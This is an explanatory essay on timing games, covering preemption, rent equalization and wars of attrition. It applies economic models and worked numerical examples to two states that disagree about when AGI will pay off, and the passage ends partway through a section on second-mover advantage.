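# Preemption games and wars of attrition when rivals disagree about when the payoff arrives

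## Games in which the choice is when to move

A timing game is a contest in which each player chooses only the date of one irreversible move. The early theory dealt with duels in which two people with pistols walk towards each other, and each has to decide when to fire as the shot gets easier with every step. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, trace this work to a conference that the RAND Corporation held in 1949. Economists have since used the same mathematics to study when firms adopt a new technology, enter a market or leave one.

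This kind of game also fits two states that can each commit to an all-out programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Suppose that one state, the believer, expects the payoff within a few years, while the other, the sceptic, expects it in several decades or doubts that it will come at all. These labels are not a judgement about which state is right. The United States and China may be in something like this position. The questions are which state moves first, how early it moves, and whether their disagreement makes the contest more or less dangerous.

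### Leading, following and moving together

In a timing game between two players, the player who moves first, at date t, is the leader and receives L(t). The other player, the follower, receives F(t). If both move first at the same date t, each receives M(t). Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) use this setup in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, but write S for M. F(t) accounts for everything that happens after the first move, including any later move by the follower, so these three functions of t describe the whole game.

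Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, use the example of two coffee shops in one town. Both run the same franchise, and competition has driven their profits to zero. Either shop can pay to switch to a different franchise, which would leave each with a market to itself. As an illustration, suppose the old market is worth 100 and switching costs 30. If the new market is worth 120, the shop that switches ends up with 90 and the shop that stays ends up with 100, so both want a switch to happen but each wants the other to pay for it. If the new market is worth 150, the shop that switches ends up with 120 and the other still gets 100, so each wants to be the one that switches. In both cases, the worst result is that they switch at the same time, because they are then competitors again and each has spent 30.

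With the new market at 150, L is above F and the shops are in a preemption game, in which each is tempted to move just before the other. With the new market at 120, F is above L. If waiting also lowers their payoffs, the shops are in a war of attrition, in which each prefers that the other move or give way first. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson define a war of attrition as a game in which following gives a higher payoff than leading or tying, and the payoff to leading falls over time. A player who has to lead would therefore rather do it early.

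Waiting often increases the available payoff in a preemption game. Park and Smith describe a game called grab-the-dollar, in which a pot of money on a table grows by one unit each round until someone takes it. Both players want a bigger pot, but each knows the other may take it first.

The ordering of L and F can also change during the game. In Steg and Thijssen's model the values of the two markets fluctuate at random, so two shops that are each waiting for the other can end up racing to go first, even though neither has changed its plans. The change can also be predictable, as in Steg (2016), *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, where the cost of a new technology falls over time and the first of two firms to adopt it gains more than the second. While the technology is still very expensive, F is above L and neither firm wants to lead. The curves cross at the preemption date,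 the earliest date at which a player would rather lead than follow, and L then stays above F until the technology is cheap enough that a follower would adopt it at once. Between identical rivals, the first move tends to come at the preemption date, when leading is worth no more than following, a result that economists call rent equalization.

### The value of waiting

Even a player with no rival has a reason to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 to build a factory that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, so $110 next year is worth $100 now.

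If the firm builds today, its expected revenue is worth $1,100 and its expected gain is $300. If it waits a year and builds only when the price has gone up, its expected gain in today's money is $386. The $86 difference is the option value, the gain from keeping an irreversible move available instead of making it now.

The $86 is the average gain from waiting over two equally likely cases. If the price rises, the firm that waited is about $27 worse off than if it had built at once, because missing the first year's sale outweighs the benefit of paying the $800 later. If the price falls, the firm that waited is $200 better off, because it avoided building a factory that would have lost that amount. Half of $200 less half of $27 is about $86.

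The option has value only because the firm cannot undo the investment. If it could always sell the factory for what it cost, it might as well build now and sell if the price fell. Pindyck calculates that the firm should also build immediately if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales it would miss by waiting then outweigh the protection against a bad year.

A rival can take away a firm's option to wait. Pindyck mentions a competitor about to enter a market that is only large enough for one firm. The firm must then choose between earning $300 by building today and getting nothing, so it builds, although it would have waited without the competitor. In every preemption game, a player weighs what it would gain by waiting against the chance that its rival will move first.

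### Plans that survive the rival's move

One way to model a timing game is to have each side choose a date. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum 1981), each of two firms commits at the outset to a date for adopting a new technology and keeps to it whatever the other does. In equilibrium, one firm adopts early and the other late, and the early firm earns more.

The late firm accepts this arrangement because its rival has committed itself to adopting at a fixed date, say year five, even if the late firm adopts first. Adopting shortly before year five would then give the late firm a lead of only a few months, which would hardly repay the expense. But a rival that had lost the lead would do better to wait beyond year five, until the technology was cheaper. Once the late firm sees this, it can expect a long lead from moving early, and the arrangement no longer holds.

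Subgame perfection rules such plans out. It requires a plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, including points the players do not expect to reach, and so excludes threats a player would not want to carry out. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed the adoption problem under this requirement and found that the threat of preemption equalizes the payoffs of two rivals. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, argues that their approach is preferable because firms can see a rival adopt and will want to respond.

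That argument depends on how well the players can observe each other. Hoppe (2002) points out in a survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, that fixing dates in advance amounts to assuming that news of the rival's move takes infinitely long to arrive. A state cannot react to a programme it has not detected, so a well-hidden programme would make the contest more like one with fixed dates. So would a state's having to settle its timetable years in advance. Still, if each side can observe the other even moderately well, subgame perfection is the better assumption.

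### What the rivals can disagree about

"When will AGI pay off?" is really several questions. A government has to judge when the payoff starts, how fast it grows after that, and how long the leader keeps its lead before the follower catches up. Suppose the lead starts to pay s years from now, at a rate of x a year, that this income grows at rate g, and that the lead lasts D years. With a discount rate of r (different from g), the lead is worth today

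x · e^(−rs) · (1 − e^(−(r−g)D)) / (r − g).

If x is 100, r is 10 per cent, there is no growth and the lead lasts ten years, the lead is worth about 468 to a believer who expects the payoff to start in three years and about 86 to a sceptic who expects it to start in twenty. Only the believer has a reason to pay for a crash programme that costs 200 up front.

With the believer's three-year date held fixed, the value still depends on the other two beliefs. Growth of 5 per cent a year raises it from 468 to about 583. Without growth, cutting the lead from ten years to two lowers it from 468 to about 134, which is less than the programme costs. So a state can agree with the believer about the date and still stay out because it expects to catch up quickly. An outsider who sees a government hold back cannot tell from that alone whether it thinks AGI is far away or thinks the lead will be short.

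The three beliefs also affect the game differently. A late start reduces the prize but not the cost of moving now, which makes waiting more attractive. Growth makes a lead worth more, but if the prize grows whether or not anyone has moved, it also gives players a reason to wait, as in grab-the-dollar. The length of the lead most directly affects the gap between L and F. In Steg's adoption model, the lead ends when the follower adopts. At the other extreme, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the first state to achieve AGI dominates permanently and the second gets approximately nothing.

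The outcome also depends on what each side knows about the other's beliefs. Rivals may disagree openly, each knowing what the other expects, or they may have to guess. A believer who knows that its rival is a sceptic can work out roughly how long the rival will wait, but one who is unsure may have to act as though the rival could move tomorrow. Doubt about a rival can instead delay moves. In Hendricks's model, each firm suspects that the other may be an imitator who never goes first, and even a small doubt lets both wait past the preemption date.

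Standard economic theory handles hidden expectations much more easily than open disagreement. Most models assume a common prior, meaning that players start from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received since. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior must assign an event the same probability if their estimates are common knowledge, that is, if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. With a common prior, a government that learned its rival's forecast would have to treat it as evidence, and the two forecasts would converge. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their preferences but are so reluctant to let them differ in their probabilities.

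The usual defence of assuming common priors is that shared experience eventually removes disagreement. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, examine this claim for two people who start from different priors and watch the same infinite series of signals. If both are certain how to interpret the signals, they end up agreeing under very mild conditions, but if they are uncertain, agreement is not guaranteed. The uncertain case seems close to the situation with AGI, where two governments can look at the same test results from the same AI systems and one may conclude that the systems are about to take over most office work while the other concludes only that they are good at tests. Open disagreement is therefore reasonable to study here, though either government may have misread the other.

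### What counts as the move

None of this settles what the irreversible move would be in a contest over AGI, and the game changes with the answer.

One possible move is to start a crash programme. The leader bears the expense and the risk that the approach fails, while the follower watches. If the follower can copy what works, or learns from the leader's failure that the idea was premature, the follower's payoff, F, may exceed the leader's, L. Hoppe reports that, for this reason, a low enough chance of success can turn a preemption game into a waiting game. A crash programme is also only partly irreversible, because a government that changed its mind could resell its computers and recover some of the money. Pindyck observes that computers, unlike steel plants, are useful to many industries, but that they resell for well below their purchase price even when new.

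Tan treats deploying a finished system as the move and assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose whether to cooperate or defect before any race begins. If the second to deploy gets next to nothing, L is far above F and the game is a preemption game. But if a state that deployed a year later could recover most of the lost ground, F would be much higher and the pressure to go first would be weaker.

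The move can also be giving up. Two states that are both spending heavily on a race may each be waiting for the other to drop out, in which case the first to stop loses the prize to the other. This is a war of attrition. The term "leader" is awkward here, because it now refers to the player who concedes first and loses. The same two states could play a preemption game over when to start the race and a war of attrition over when to quit it.

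In all of these senses, a player preempts by making its own move first, not by attacking its rival. The rival can still move later, and is harmed by being second. In strategic studies, preemption usually means attacking an enemy who seems about to attack, whereas a preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. L, F and M do not describe the payoffs of a preventive attack, because it need not bring the attacker any closer to AGI and it risks war. The expectations that drive the timing game still matter, however, because a state has more reason to consider a preventive attack if it believes it is about to lose the race permanently than if it expects nothing to come of the race for thirty years.

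## Why the threat of being beaten makes rivals move too early

An example illustrates rent equalization. Two identical firms can each buy a new technology. A firm earns 2 a year if only it has the technology, 1 a year if both firms have it, and nothing if it doesn't have it. The discount rate is 5 per cent. The technology's price is 40 today and falls by 5 per cent a year, so the cost of buying at date t, discounted to today, is 40e^(−0.1t).

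The leader has to anticipate the follower, so the follower's decision comes first. Delaying the purchase by a year saves the follower about 10 per cent of the price, half because the price falls and half because the firm keeps its money for another year, but the follower loses the 1 it would have earned. The follower therefore does better to wait until the price has dropped to 10, which takes 27.7 years. In today's money, its income from then on is worth 5 and the purchase costs 2.5, so F is 2.5 however early the leader moved.

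A leader with no fear of being beaten would reason the same way. It would earn 2 a year at first, so it would buy when the price reached 20, after 13.9 years. In today's money, its income would be worth 15 and its cost 10, leaving a gain of 5.

If the firms fix their dates in advance, as in *On the diffusion of new technology*, these two dates form an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own date. If the late firm bought just before its rival's date of year 13.9, it would pay 10 for income worth 10 and gain nothing, whereas it gains 2.5 by waiting until year 27.7.

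When the firms can respond to each other, as Fudenberg and Tirole assume, a firm that lost the lead in year 13.9 would wait until year 27.7. The firm that moves first therefore has the technology to itself for almost 14 years and earns a payoff of nearly 5. Both firms can work this out, so each plans to move a little before the other. Leading is still worth 4.5 in year 10 and 3.8 in year 8, so the planned dates keep moving earlier until 5.8 years, when leading and following are both worth 2.5. Leading in year 5 would be worth only 1.9, so a firm would rather follow.

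| Year of first move | Price that year | L (leading) | F (following) | M (moving together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | −8.7 |
| 5.8 | 30 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −2.6 |
| 13.9 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 27.7 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The algebra is short. With x standing for e^(−0.05t), the leader's payoff is

L = 40x − 40x² − 5.

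This equals 2.5 when x is 3/4 or 1/4, which correspond to 5.8 and 27.7 years. L exceeds F between those dates, and the earlier date is the preemption date.

The leader pays 30 for what it could have bought for 20 eight years later. In today's money, moving early brings in an extra 10 of income but costs an extra 12.5. The net loss of 2.5 equals the advantage the leader would otherwise have had over the follower. The follower still buys in year 27.7 and is no worse off, so the two firms together lose a third of the 7.5 they would have shared.

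How much value the race destroys depends on what the loser gets. Suppose a second adopter earns nothing and the leader keeps earning 2 a year forever. Without a rival, a firm would again buy after 13.9 years and gain 10. With a rival, F is zero, and leading is already worth zero today because the price and the value of the income are both 40. The first purchase therefore happens immediately, and the whole gain of 10 disappears. Tan assumes similar payoffs for AGI.

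### The risk of moving at the same moment

The argument so far leaves out how two firms that both want to move in year 5.8 avoid moving together, which would leave each with −7.5. Neither firm wants to move if it is sure that the other will. But if one is sure that the other will wait for a while, it would rather wait too, because L is still rising, so no pair of definite dates suits both firms.

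Fudenberg and Tirole's solution is a mixed strategy, in which each firm moves with some probability. Call the probability that the rival moves at a given moment p. A firm that moves gets L if the rival holds back and M if the rival moves too, so its average payoff is (1 − p)L + pM. A firm that holds back can expect F, because either its rival moves now or the race continues and brings its payoff down to F anyway. A firm is willing to leave the decision to chance only if the two options are worth the same, which gives

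p = (L − F) / (L − M).

The probability p that each firm moves on a given try is higher when leading has a larger advantage over following, and lower when a collision would cost more. In the example, p is zero at the preemption date, 0.29 in year 10 and 0.5 in year 13.9. If neither firm moves, they try again without any time passing, until at least one does. They end up moving together with probability p / (2 − p).

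At the preemption date, the chance that both firms buy at once is zero, and each is equally likely to lead. If the firms learn of the technology only in year 10, when leading is already worth much more than following, at least one buys immediately, and there is a 17 per cent chance that both do and lose 2.6 each. If they learn of it in year 13.9, that chance is one in three. Each firm's average payoff is still 2.5 in both cases, because the risk of collision offsets the gain that buying earlier would otherwise have offset. Rivals who know of an opportunity well in advance can therefore settle who leads without a collision, but a sudden breakthrough may cause both to buy at once.

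Many models remove the risk of both players moving at once by assuming that a coin toss picks one winner whenever both try to move. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, object that this risk is one of the main features of these contests. The objection seems right for two governments, since both can go ahead with crash programmes at the same time.

Trying again "without any time passing" is an odd idea, and Fudenberg and Tirole justified it only by analogy with a simpler game played in rounds. Steg supplied the missing proof in 2016 by restricting the firms to a fixed list of dates. He shows that, for any such list, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy. As the gaps between the dates shrink towards zero, its payoffs and probabilities approach Fudenberg and Tirole's.

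Steg's formulas also apply when the gaps between decisions are not small. If the firms in the example can act only once a year, neither moves before year 6. Each then moves with probability 2.5 per cent in year 6, 10 per cent in year 7 and 17 per cent in year 8, if nobody has moved before. The first purchase is more likely than not to come by year 9, but there is about a one in eight chance that both firms buy in the same year. With monthly decisions, the typical date of the first purchase falls to about year 6.6, and the chance that both buy in the same month is under 4 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff is 2.5 in both cases. Slower decisions postpone the first move without making either firm better off, because the higher risk of buying at the same time offsets the gain from waiting. A contest between governments with annual budgets may be closer to the yearly case.

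The proof covers only equilibria in which both firms behave alike. Steg notes that in other equilibria the firms take turns, with one ready to move in some periods and its rival in the rest. The outcome then depends on whose turn comes first, and it need not converge as the periods get shorter.

### When waiting together is also an equilibrium

In the example, a firm whose rival buys first loses only the chance to buy first itself. Suppose instead that each firm earns 0.8 a year while neither has the technology, and that a firm's income drops to zero once only its rival has it. Everything else stays the same.

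The preemption date is still 5.8 years, because both the leader and the follower collect the 0.8 a year until someone moves. The income up to that date is worth 4 to each firm in today's money, so preemption yields 6.5 each instead of 2.5. But the firms now do much better by waiting. If both buy together in about year 60, when the price is down to 2, each gets 16.1. Nearly all of this comes from keeping the existing income, since never buying would be worth 16.

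Neither firm gains by breaking such an arrangement. The best time to break it is year 24.1, and the other firm would respond by buying in year 27.7. The firm that broke it would have the technology to itself for less than four years and would get 14.6 in total. An agreement to buy together therefore holds if it is worth at least 14.6 to each firm, which is true of any shared date from about year 28 to year 60. After year 60, both would rather buy at once than wait.

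The firms can both wait without a contract, as long as each expects the other to wait. If each instead expects the other to move as soon as leading becomes worthwhile, they race to move first and get 6.5 each. The same firms, with the same costs and incomes, can end up in either equilibrium.

Rivals can wait and move together only if their existing income is large enough. Fudenberg and Tirole found that late joint adoption is an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. In this example, that requires the firms to earn at least 0.5 a year before anyone moves. Below that, moving alone at the best time is always worth more than moving together at the best joint date, so the race is the only equilibrium. Two states can therefore avoid the race if both are comfortable with the status quo, but not if both are dissatisfied with it.

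Hoppe points out that both firms can be worse off in a preemption equilibrium than if one of them could credibly commit not to preempt. In the version with an existing income, suppose one firm binds itself to follow. Its rival then waits until year 24.1 and gets 14.6, while the follower gets 13.7, more than twice what it would get from the race. The promise is hard to make believable, because the firm would be tempted to break it as year 24 approached.

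Steg found further equilibria between full trust and an all-out race. The firms plan to move together late, but from some earlier date each thinks there is a small chance at every moment that the other will move. That chance is just large enough to make moving and waiting equally attractive. If this suspicion begins in year 20 of the example, each firm's expected payoff is 14.4, and there is a 78 per cent chance that both wait until the joint date. If it begins in year 10, the expected payoff is only 10.8, and the chance that both wait is less than 4 per cent. An earlier start lowers the payoff because the value of leading is still climbing steeply then, so only a substantial risk of being beaten would make a firm willing to move.

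### Three or more players

Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that equal payoffs are not guaranteed once there are more than two firms. With two, the firm left behind buys on the date that suits it best. The first mover can shift its date a little without changing that response, so each firm can keep moving earlier than the other until leading and following are worth the same. With three firms, the first move leaves two rivals in a timing game of their own. They might race each other or wait together, and a small change in the date of the first move could switch them from one to the other. The value of leading would then jump, and there may be no date at which all three roles are worth the same.

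Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, identify a condition under which payoffs remain equal for any number of players. A player that has not yet moved must earn the same income however many others have moved. This rules out the joint-waiting equilibria, so only one outcome can follow each move. The condition suits firms entering a market where they have no existing business to lose, but it fits states poorly because they would care how many of their rivals had AGI.

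Even under this condition, when there are three players, stronger competition for second place can delay the first move. In one of Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's cases, the only firm in the market earns 440 a year, two firms earn 240 each and three earn 150 each. Solving their equations puts the three moves at about 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9 years. If two firms earn 300 each instead, second place becomes more valuable, and competition for it brings the second move forward to about year 11. The first mover would then have too little time alone to justify the extra cost of moving earlier, so the first two firms move together at about year 11, roughly half a year later than the first move in the original case.

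The result also depends on how cheaply a firm can threaten to move. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite a 1988 model by Mills in which a firm has to invest in stages. Threatening to go first then costs money, and the eventual leader can keep almost all the profit a firm without rivals would earn. An AGI programme that needs years to build power stations and data centres looks more like Mills's case than a single purchase. But a state that has already built them for other reasons can threaten to start a crash programme at little extra cost.

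### What uncertainty adds

In the adoption example, everybody knows how fast the price will fall. If the value of the prize moves unpredictably, a player has another reason to wait, the option value that Pindyck's factory illustrates. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, asks how much of this option value remains when there are two players.

If the first to act takes everything, competition eliminates the value of waiting. Suppose a project's value has no upward or downward trend but fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. By the standard formula, a firm without rivals should wait until the project is worth about 1.86 times its cost. With two identical rivals, each would try to act just before the other, so one of them would end up acting as soon as the project was worth slightly more than it cost.

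But starting research rarely guarantees winning. In Weeds's own model, two firms can each pay to begin research toward a single patent. Once a firm starts, its discovery could come at any time, with a constant probability per year. The firm that starts first may win before the other begins, but if it doesn't, the two have equal chances once both have started. The patent's value also fluctuates while they wait.

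When one rival starts first, the follower's project loses value because the leader may make the discovery before it, which gives the follower a reason to hold off. But waiting also becomes riskier, since the leader could now end the contest on any day, and this makes the follower start sooner. A rival that expects a quick response has less to gain from going first and may prefer not to.

Weeds finds that either effect can dominate, depending on the parameter values. In some cases, one firm starts well before the other and competition erodes the option value. In others, both firms can wait and then start together, even later than a firm without rivals would. When both are researching, each wins the patent only half the time, so the patent must be worth more to justify paying for the research. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race because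 nobody wants to start the sprint too soon.

This joint delay is longer than the firms themselves would choose if they could cooperate fully. Weeds calculates that they would then begin one project and add the second later, and that the first would start sooner than it does when both fear setting off a race. How much this fear delays research depends heavily on how soon the follower would react. A state that expects its rival to match a crash programme within months has much less reason to launch one than a state that expects a five-year lead.

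Uncertainty can also set off a race when prospects get worse. Grenadier (1996), in *The Strategic Exercise of Options*, models property developers deciding when to build to explain why some markets see sudden bursts of construction, sometimes while demand and property values are falling. Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, explains that when demand is high, a first mover cannot keep its rival out, so both may prefer to wait for demand to rise further. If demand falls instead, it may reach a level at which only one of them can profitably build for the time being. Leading is then worth more than following, so each rushes to be first. Steg also found that the published arguments for Grenadier's model and several similar ones were incomplete, and supplied the missing steps. The behaviour Grenadier described is still an equilibrium in the corrected analysis, but there are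 also equilibria in which the firms avoid preemption and may both be better off.

Greater uncertainty can hasten the first move rather than delay it. Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, consider projects in which the leader gains when the follower joins, as when a second firm makes a network more useful. Rent equalization puts the first move at the point where the value of leading, L, rises above the value of following, F. Greater uncertainty raises both values but can raise L by more, so the crossing point comes earlier. Mason and Weeds obtain this result when existing uncertainty is fairly small. It probably has little bearing on a contest in which the follower's success harms the leader.

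### Laboratory and field evidence

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) tested the effect of competition on 72 students. Each student watched the value of an investment on a screen. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second, with an upward trend, but the investment could vanish at any moment. A student who took the investment earned its value minus a private cost, which the computer drew at random between 50 and 80. Students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three in which only the first to invest earned anything, and then 10 more rounds alone.

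Half of the students faced conditions in which a lone player should wait until the investment's value reached about 1.5 times its cost. For the other half, the multiple was about 1.8. With a cost of 65, the player should wait for a value of about 98 in the first case and 117 in the second. In a group of three, the same player should invest at 70 or less in both cases.

The students followed this pattern. They invested at a median value of about 80 or 87 when they played alone, depending on the conditions, and 66 or 67 in both kinds of group. The player with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 per cent. But the students who played alone mostly invested much earlier than they should have, so the measured effect of competition was smaller than the theory predicts.

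The groups also became more aggressive with practice. Players at first demanded a profit of about 7 or 8 points over their cost, close to the best they could do if everyone used a fixed margin. The margin then shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, until they were moving earlier than in equilibrium. The evidence was mixed on the theory's prediction that players with higher costs accept smaller margins. In the published version, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) also report qualified support for this prediction and clear support for the others.

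This is good evidence that people give up the value of waiting when someone else can take the prize. It is weaker evidence for rent equalization between two rivals, because there were three players with different costs and the losers got nothing. The players also all knew the same odds, so the experiment cannot show how players behave when they disagree about when the prize will pay off.

Field studies have to separate preemption from the other effects of competition. Hoppe reports a 1999 study by Genesove of how American daily newspapers adopted offset presses. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press between 1964 and 1967. This fits the theory, because the survivor no longer had a rival to beat, but a paper without competition may also have had less to gain from better printing. A 1993 study by Karshenas and Stoneman of computer-controlled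 machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. The firm's size and price expectations mattered more.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, measured preemption more directly, using data on when American hospitals acquired magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. Schmidt-Dengler estimated the profits and costs behind these decisions and simulated the hospitals' behavior under different assumptions. Competition substantially changed adoption dates and profits. Most of the change came from business stealing, where one hospital's scanner draws patients from another. Preemption accounted for a statistically significant but small share.

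Preemption had a larger effect on American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, a working paper on that market, starts from the idea that opening early can deter rivals only in medium-sized towns, because in a small or large town everyone can predict fairly well how many cinemas there will eventually be. The paper reports that early openings followed this pattern. It estimates that strategic motives raised the number of early entrants in medium-sized towns by as much as 50 per cent, without changing the long-run number of cinemas.

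How much an early move can take away from the follower may explain the difference between scanners and cinemas. A cinema that opens first in a medium-sized town may keep a second one from ever opening. A hospital that buys a scanner early probably cannot stop its neighbour from buying one a few years later, so it has less reason to hurry.

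## Why rivals sometimes wait for each other to go first

When moving second is worth more than moving first, rivals can enter a war of attrition, in which each waits, hoping the other will go first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* describes all of the game's equilibria for general payoffs, including when the players are unequal. In some equilibria, one player concedes immediately or both wait until the game ends. In others, both hold out for a time, and each concedes at a moment the other cannot predict.

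### How fast each side gives way

Suppose two states are in a race that neither can win while the other stays in. Each state pays c a year to stay in. A state gains V if its rival drops out first and nothing if it drops out itself.

In one equilibrium, one state drops out immediately and the other would stay in however long it took. The first state does best to leave because its rival never will, and the rival's plan to stay costs it nothing because the first state leaves at once. Levin (2004) points out in *Wars of Attrition* that this outcome wastes no money on the contest. But the same reasoning holds with the roles reversed, so the payoffs alone do not determine which state leaves.

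There is also an equilibrium in which both states stay in for a while and either may drop out at any moment. Consider state i deciding whether to stay in for one more short period, dt. Staying costs c_i dt. If its rival j drops out at a rate of λ_j a year, staying also brings a chance of λ_j dt of gaining V_i. State i is willing to do either only if the cost equals the expected gain, which gives

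λ_j = c_i / V_i.

Rival i would certainly stay if rival j were more likely than this to drop out, and would leave at once if j were less likely to.

With V at 100 and c at 5 for both states, each drops out at a rate of 5 per cent a year. The combined rate is 10 per cent a year, so the contest lasts 10 years on average. Each state spends an average of 50 and has an even chance of winning 100, so on average it does no better than if it had dropped out on the first day. Together they spend 100 on average, so waiting uses up the whole prize, whereas in a preemption game rivals lose value by moving too early.

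Levin also explains why neither state can plan to drop out on a date its rival can foresee. Suppose everyone knew that one state would run out of money in year 12. Its rival would never drop out shortly before then, so the state would do better to drop out a little earlier. The same argument applies to each earlier date, so the state would drop out at the start.

### When one side has more to gain

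Now suppose the states disagree about when the prize of 100 will arrive, and each knows what the other expects. State A, the believer, expects it 5 years after its rival drops out. State B, the sceptic, expects it 25 years after. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, V is 77.88 for A and 28.65 for B. Both still pay 5 a year to stay in.

By the formula, A drops out at a rate of 5/28.65, or 17.5 per cent a year, and B at a rate of 5/77.88, or 6.4 per cent. The contest now lasts 4.2 years on average, and A loses it 73 per cent of the time, even though it has far more to gain. If each state instead expects the prize on a fixed calendar date, V grows as the date approaches and both rates fall, but A's rate is still almost three times B's.

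Each state's rate of leaving depends on what its rival stands to gain. A has so much to gain that it would stay in for even a small chance of B leaving, so A is indifferent between staying and leaving only if B leaves at a low rate. B has little to gain, so it would leave at once unless A were quite likely to leave first. A's own high stakes do not make it hold out longer, because in this equilibrium A is indifferent the whole time.

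Many theorists find this implausible. Levin gives a similar example, in which a player who values the prize at 10 wins only a third of the time against one who values it at 5. He suggests that it may be more realistic to expect the weaker player to drop out immediately. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the equilibrium "quirky" and cites a 1989 paper by Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson that also favours immediate concession by the weaker side. The doubt seems justified, because a state that is indifferent between staying and leaving has no reason of its own to leave at exactly the rate that keeps its rival indifferent.

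### Which equilibrium to expect

One way to choose among equilibria is to add a small, realistic complication to the game and see which remain. Levin adds a small chance that a player will never drop out, which leaves only one equilibrium.

Suppose this chance is 1 per cent for each state. The longer a state stays in, the more likely it seems that it will never leave. Once a state is certain that its rival will never leave, it has no reason to stay, so both must reach certainty at the same time. Reaching certainty takes 26 years at A's rate of 17.5 per cent a year and 72 years at B's rate of 6.4 per cent. B can make up the difference only if it is very likely to leave at the start. Staying in past the first day is then already strong evidence that B will never leave.

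In this example, B drops out immediately with a probability of 95 per cent. That probability falls to 77 per cent if the chance of a state that never leaves is 10 per cent, and rises to 99 per cent if the chance is 0.1 per cent. A tiny doubt about the rival's stubbornness is therefore enough to make the believer, who would otherwise probably lose, almost certain to win.

Myatt extends this result to players who know how much they value the prize but have only a rough idea of how much their rival values it. He considers three complications: a player may be unable to quit, a player may fail to notice that its rival has quit and keep fighting, or chance may decide the winner after a distant deadline. In each case, as the complication becomes very small, the player that looks weaker almost always gives up at once, even if it values the prize more. The result depends on what the players initially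 believe about each other, so each has a reason to appear more committed than it is.

Myatt's conclusion requires the players to differ clearly. The probability that one player values the prize above a given level, divided by the same probability for the other, must grow without limit as that level rises. The complication must also be very small. With a larger one, the weaker player leaves quickly but not instantly, and players who look nearly equal fight. In a later version, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), Myatt finds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. Strength depends on how likely a very high valuation seems, so a state whose ambitions are hard to read may have an advantage over one whose ambitions are known to be moderate.

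The same complications lead to a different outcome if the players look exactly alike at the start. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) studies two players whose valuations come from the same distribution. The game always has infinitely many equilibria without a complication, but adding one leaves only the symmetric equilibrium, in which both players follow the same rule and a player with a higher valuation stays in longer. The abstract limits this result to valuations with an upper bound, but a note in the appendix withdraws that limit. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) selects its equilibrium in the same way.

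Suppose that each state's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that staying in costs 5 a year. In the symmetric equilibrium, a state that values the prize at 20 stays in for about six months, one that values it at 50 for almost four years, and one that values it at 80 for about 16 years. The state with more to gain always wins, but both pay the yearly cost until the loser quits. A long and costly contest is therefore more likely between states that cannot tell which of them cares more than between an open believer and an open sceptic.

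Fluctuating payoffs can also rule out the equilibrium in which both sides drop out at random. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) model two players whose payoffs from staying in vary unpredictably and who get different payoffs from leaving. Only equilibria without random choices remain, however small the fluctuations and the difference between the players. The result may not hold more widely, because *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) analyses a broader model that includes theirs and still finds equilibria in which unequal players leave at random.

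### Where a second-mover advantage comes from

Rivals can wait for each other to start, as well as to quit, if the pioneer bears costs that a follower avoids. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, give the example of the ulcer drug Zantac, a well-known second-mover success. A pioneer has to create the market and find out what works, and a later entrant can then copy the successes and avoid the mistakes.

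In one model, two identical firms can each enter a new market whose profits fluctuate. The first to enter has the market to itself until the second arrives, and the two then share the profits equally. The second firm pays at most half of what the first paid to enter. Under these assumptions, a firm always prefers to be second.

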